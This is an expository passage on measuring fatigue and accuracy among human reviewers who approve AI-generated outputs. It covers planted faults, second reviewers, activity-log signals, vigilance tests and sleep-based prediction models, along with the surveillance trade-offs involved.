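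Liu and colleagues model raters who earn a bonus for passing a test. These raters reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass, so adding test questions increases certainty about the result far more slowly than the usual statistics would predict.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a way to check raters' consistency without knowing the right answers. Raters see 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and the employer measures how often they give the same rating. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but too few to detect that a rater is less consistent than usual on a given day. If a rater gives the same rating on 16 of 20 repeats, her true consistency could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The check also misses fatigue in a rater who always picks the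 longer answer, because her ratings stay perfectly consistent.

### A second reviewer

Having a colleague review a sample of real outputs avoids the need for planted faults, but it takes far more work when real faults are rare. Suppose 5% of outputs are faulty and the engineer also rejects 10% of the sound ones. If she catches 80% of faults, about 1.2% of the outputs she approves are faulty, and if she catches 65%, about 2.0% are. To detect that difference with the same certainty as before, a colleague who never makes mistakes would have to recheck about 3,400 approved outputs in each condition, which is 25 times the number of planted faults. The advantage is that the company can still fix every fault the colleague finds.

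Colleagues make mistakes too, so many organisations measure how often two reviewers agree. Agreement is good evidence that they apply the same standard but weaker evidence that they are right, and it can rise as both get worse. Suppose 100 outputs are faulty. Each reviewer catches 95% of the 60 obvious faults, whether rested or tired, but her chance of catching each of the 40 subtle ones falls from 57.5% to 20% when she is tired. If the reviewers' errors are independent, fatigue lowers the average number of faults each catches from 80 to 65 but raises the number of outputs they agree on from about 75 to about 82.

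| Of 100 faulty outputs | Both rested | Both tired |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by each reviewer | 80 | 65 |
| Missed by both | 7 | 26 |
| Same verdict from both | 75 | 82 |

When both reviewers are tired, they agree more often because they now miss most of the subtle faults together. A manager who tracked only agreement would think the reviews had improved. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, they would miss only about 12 of the same faults when tired, and their agreement would fall from 68% to about 55%.

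The second reviewer should therefore be rested, ideally from a different shift, and should give her verdict before seeing the first, since the Greek teachers who corrected marks tended to stay close to the existing mark. The effect of shared tiredness will vary with the work. English mammogram readers found no more cancers when the second reader worked through the batch in the opposite order, but those batches took only 20 to 30 minutes.

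### Signs in the activity log

Review software already records how long each item stays open and what the reviewer decides, so behavioural signs cost almost nothing to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose several. Reviews might get shorter while approvals stay constant, or stop getting longer when the work is more complex. Reviewers might override the machine less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. All of these have innocent explanations:

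| Sign | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reviews | She is skimming | She knows this part of the code by now |
| More approvals | She has stopped looking for faults | The agent makes fewer of them |
| Fewer overrides | She follows the machine's advice | The advice is right more often |
| Fewer files opened | She no longer checks the evidence | The summary already includes it |

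Whether reviewers speed up or slow down is a poor guide to whether they are making more errors. Mammogram readers sped up by about a quarter over 200 cases with no clear loss of detection, while radiologists who looked for fractures after a night shift slowed down by 45% and were less accurate. A check for hasty reviews would have flagged the mammogram readers and missed the radiologists whose accuracy fell.

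Latscha and colleagues found that as a session went on, airport screeners spent less time on the images in which they missed a threat, but about as long as before on those in which they found one. Stopping the search too early could explain this. But an employer can't use this pattern as a live warning, because it doesn't know which threats a screener has missed unless it planted them.

Whether review time rises with complexity may be more useful to track than review time alone. If an engineer normally spends five minutes on a small change and 20 on a large one, but late on a Thursday spends six minutes on each, it is unlikely that the engineer has simply become faster. The large change may still have been easy to review, though, if it was 400 lines of routine renaming.

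Approval and override rates depend heavily on what the machine produces, as with the rise in approvals of AI-written code on GitHub. Comparing the same reviewer's approvals on similar items at different hours is more informative. Even then, most alarms may be false. Suppose that ten of every 100 shifts involve a serious decline, and that a warning sign appears in six of those ten and in 18 of the other 90. Of the 24 flagged shifts, 18, or three-quarters, would be fine. Such a sign is accurate enough for deciding where to plant deliberate errors or send a second reviewer, but not for sending anybody home.

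### Tests of alertness

An employer can also measure the reviewer's state, usually with the psychomotor vigilance task, the reaction-time test from the sleep experiments. *Reliability and validity of a 3-min psychomotor vigilance task* reports that speed on a three-minute version correlated with speed on the standard ten-minute version at 0.72 to 0.89. The short test also correlated clearly with performance on three of four aviation-related tasks. Nobody in these studies was reading code or judging a chatbot, so it is unknown how well the test predicts missed faults.

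*Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (Mollicone, Kan and colleagues, 2023) reports 95,493 uses of the short test by the crews and support staff of an American air ambulance company. They took it on a tablet at the start and end of duty and after night flights. They failed if they made 12 or more errors, counting both premature taps and responses slower than 355 milliseconds.

People failed only 2.1% of the tests. At the start of duty, those who reported seven to nine hours of sleep failed 1.5% of the time, and those who reported less than four hours failed 4.5% of the time. This difference suggests that the test measures something relevant. But more than 95% of the people who had slept less than four hours passed. Some of them may have been alert enough to work. The study can't show whether they were, because it didn't compare test results with errors on the job. Several of its authors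 work for the company that sells the test.

The pass mark is lenient, too. According to Mollicone and colleagues, people typically make 8 to 11 errors after five days with only four hours in bed a night, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 grams per decilitre. So the engineer would probably pass after her week of five-hour nights. Lowering the threshold to eight errors would catch more people like her but flag 6.7% of all tests.

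Three tests a day would take nine minutes, about 2% of an eight-hour shift. People also need practice, since crew members failed 10.6% of their first two attempts. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* points out that a controller can't take the test on duty without withdrawing attention from the aircraft. Most reviewers can pause between items, though an engineer handling a server failure may not want to.

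Eye tracking avoids that interruption. A camera records where the reviewer looks and how long her eyes stay closed. The radiologists were slower to look at the fracture after a night shift, so gaze can change along with accuracy. When a reviewer misses a planted fault, the recording could show whether she looked at the faulty line. On real outputs, nobody knows where the fault is, and a long look may mean careful thought or inattention. The equipment costs more than a reaction test, and it has to film people while they work.

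### Predicting alertness from sleep and the clock

If an employer knows when somebody slept and what time it is, it may not need to test her at all. Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness*, compared such facts with people's own ratings. Seventeen adults lived in a laboratory for about three weeks on "days" of almost 43 hours, which separated the effects of the body clock from those of time awake. Eight of them had the equivalent of eight hours in bed per 24, and nine had 5.6. They regularly rated how alert they felt and took the vigilance task. Bermudez and colleagues then fitted formulas that predicted each person's average reaction time:

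| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Body-clock phase | 35% |
| Hours since waking | 44% |
| Accumulated sleep loss | 51% |
| Self-rated alertness | 53% |
| Phase, hours awake and sleep loss | 66% |
| All four | 73% |

Self-rated alertness was the best single predictor of scores on the vigilance task, an addition test, and a test of matching symbols to digits. The three outside facts together predicted vigilance scores better than the rating did, but adding the rating improved the prediction further. An employer who wants the best prediction should collect all four.

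Self-rated alertness alone was a weak predictor of lapses. Even when people's ratings were in the most alert fifth, 56% of their tests contained at least one lapse, compared with 92% in the least alert fifth. Ratings were especially misleading during the biological night after accumulated sleep loss, even if people had been awake for only two to ten hours. For example, an engineer who is short on sleep, naps until 2 a.m. and starts approving commands at 4 a.m. may feel more reassured by the nap than she should.

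These percentages are probably higher than an employer would get. The formulas used each person's own earlier results, and without those results the share explained fell from 73% to 40%. Bermudez and colleagues also fitted and assessed the formulas on the same 17 people. Since participants rated only their alertness, the study doesn't test calibration.

Airlines use similar formulas, called biomathematical models, to assess rosters. *Fatigue Monitoring Through Wearables* describes their success as moderate. The models use group averages, so they can't predict how tired a particular person will be, and they don't account for the type of task. In a study of 324 pilots covered by the review *Sleep, time, and space*, one model's predictions correlated at 0.57 with reaction time. The pilots' own fatigue ratings correlated with it at 0.74, so self-ratings were useful here too.

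*Aircrew rostering workload patterns and associated fatigue and sleepiness scores* warns that models that estimate fatigue from working hours and sleep may overlook many tired people. However, one model's average scores for each time of day matched the relative risk of pilot errors after adjustment by a single constant. This supports using a model to plan a rota, where averages matter, but gives little support for using it to decide whether one engineer is fit for tonight's shift. Using a model to plan a rota takes little extra work, since the company already knows the working hours and can estimate the sleep.

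### Whether feedback or training helps

Outside measurements could also make reviewers' self-assessments more accurate. Bermudez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated their performance more accurately on tasks that gave them feedback. Planted faults would provide feedback to code reviewers, who otherwise get little.

Feedback is likely to improve calibration more than resolution. An engineer who learns that she overrates her night work can ask a colleague to reread all of it, but she still won't know which verdicts are wrong. The company could test whether she can pick out her errors by asking how confident she is about a few planted items. Asking about every item might make her less accurate, because constantly rating confidence seemed to lower accuracy in the laboratory.

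The figures should cover weeks, because a single night's score, such as eight out of ten, is mostly noise. The reviewer should also receive them when she is rested, because people who had been awake for 62 hours made poor use of feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to notice their own fatigue, but they don't report a trial of it. Such training might persuade an engineer that a week of short nights impairs her even if she feels normal, and this alone could lead her to swap a shift. It is less likely to prevent errors she can't see when she makes them. Until someone tests the training, a company has no good reason to accept it in place of measurement.

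### The objection to surveillance

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers' behaviour is workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data to judge performance. A log that a company keeps to offer breaks can become evidence for dismissing someone. Sleep records and alertness tests are more intrusive, because they can reveal a new baby, a second job or an illness. In the air ambulance study, people who slept more than nine hours failed more often than those who slept seven to nine, and Mollicone and colleagues suggest that medical conditions may be the reason.

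Surveillance can also make a measure less accurate by giving people a stake in the result, an effect known as Goodhart's law. If reviews under five minutes count against the engineer, she can leave the page open while she does something else. If she loses pay whenever she reports less than six hours of sleep, she will report six. The air ambulance staff had less reason to cheat because they could withdraw from duty without penalty when they felt unfit.

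Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on planted images. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months they studied, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to reach 0.8 and none had seen enough for 0.9, so penalties based on those scores would have punished some screeners for bad luck.

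Planted faults are the easiest of these methods to defend because they test the work, not the reviewer's body or private life. A company that uses them to compare night shifts with day shifts can discard the names once it has paired each reviewer's results. One person's nightly score is too noisy to act on, so the main loss is the chance to find reviewers who are weak at all hours. That loss matters because differences between airport screeners were much larger than the effects of time on task. A company that wants to identify weak reviewers should tell reviewers beforehand and collect months of results before it acts.
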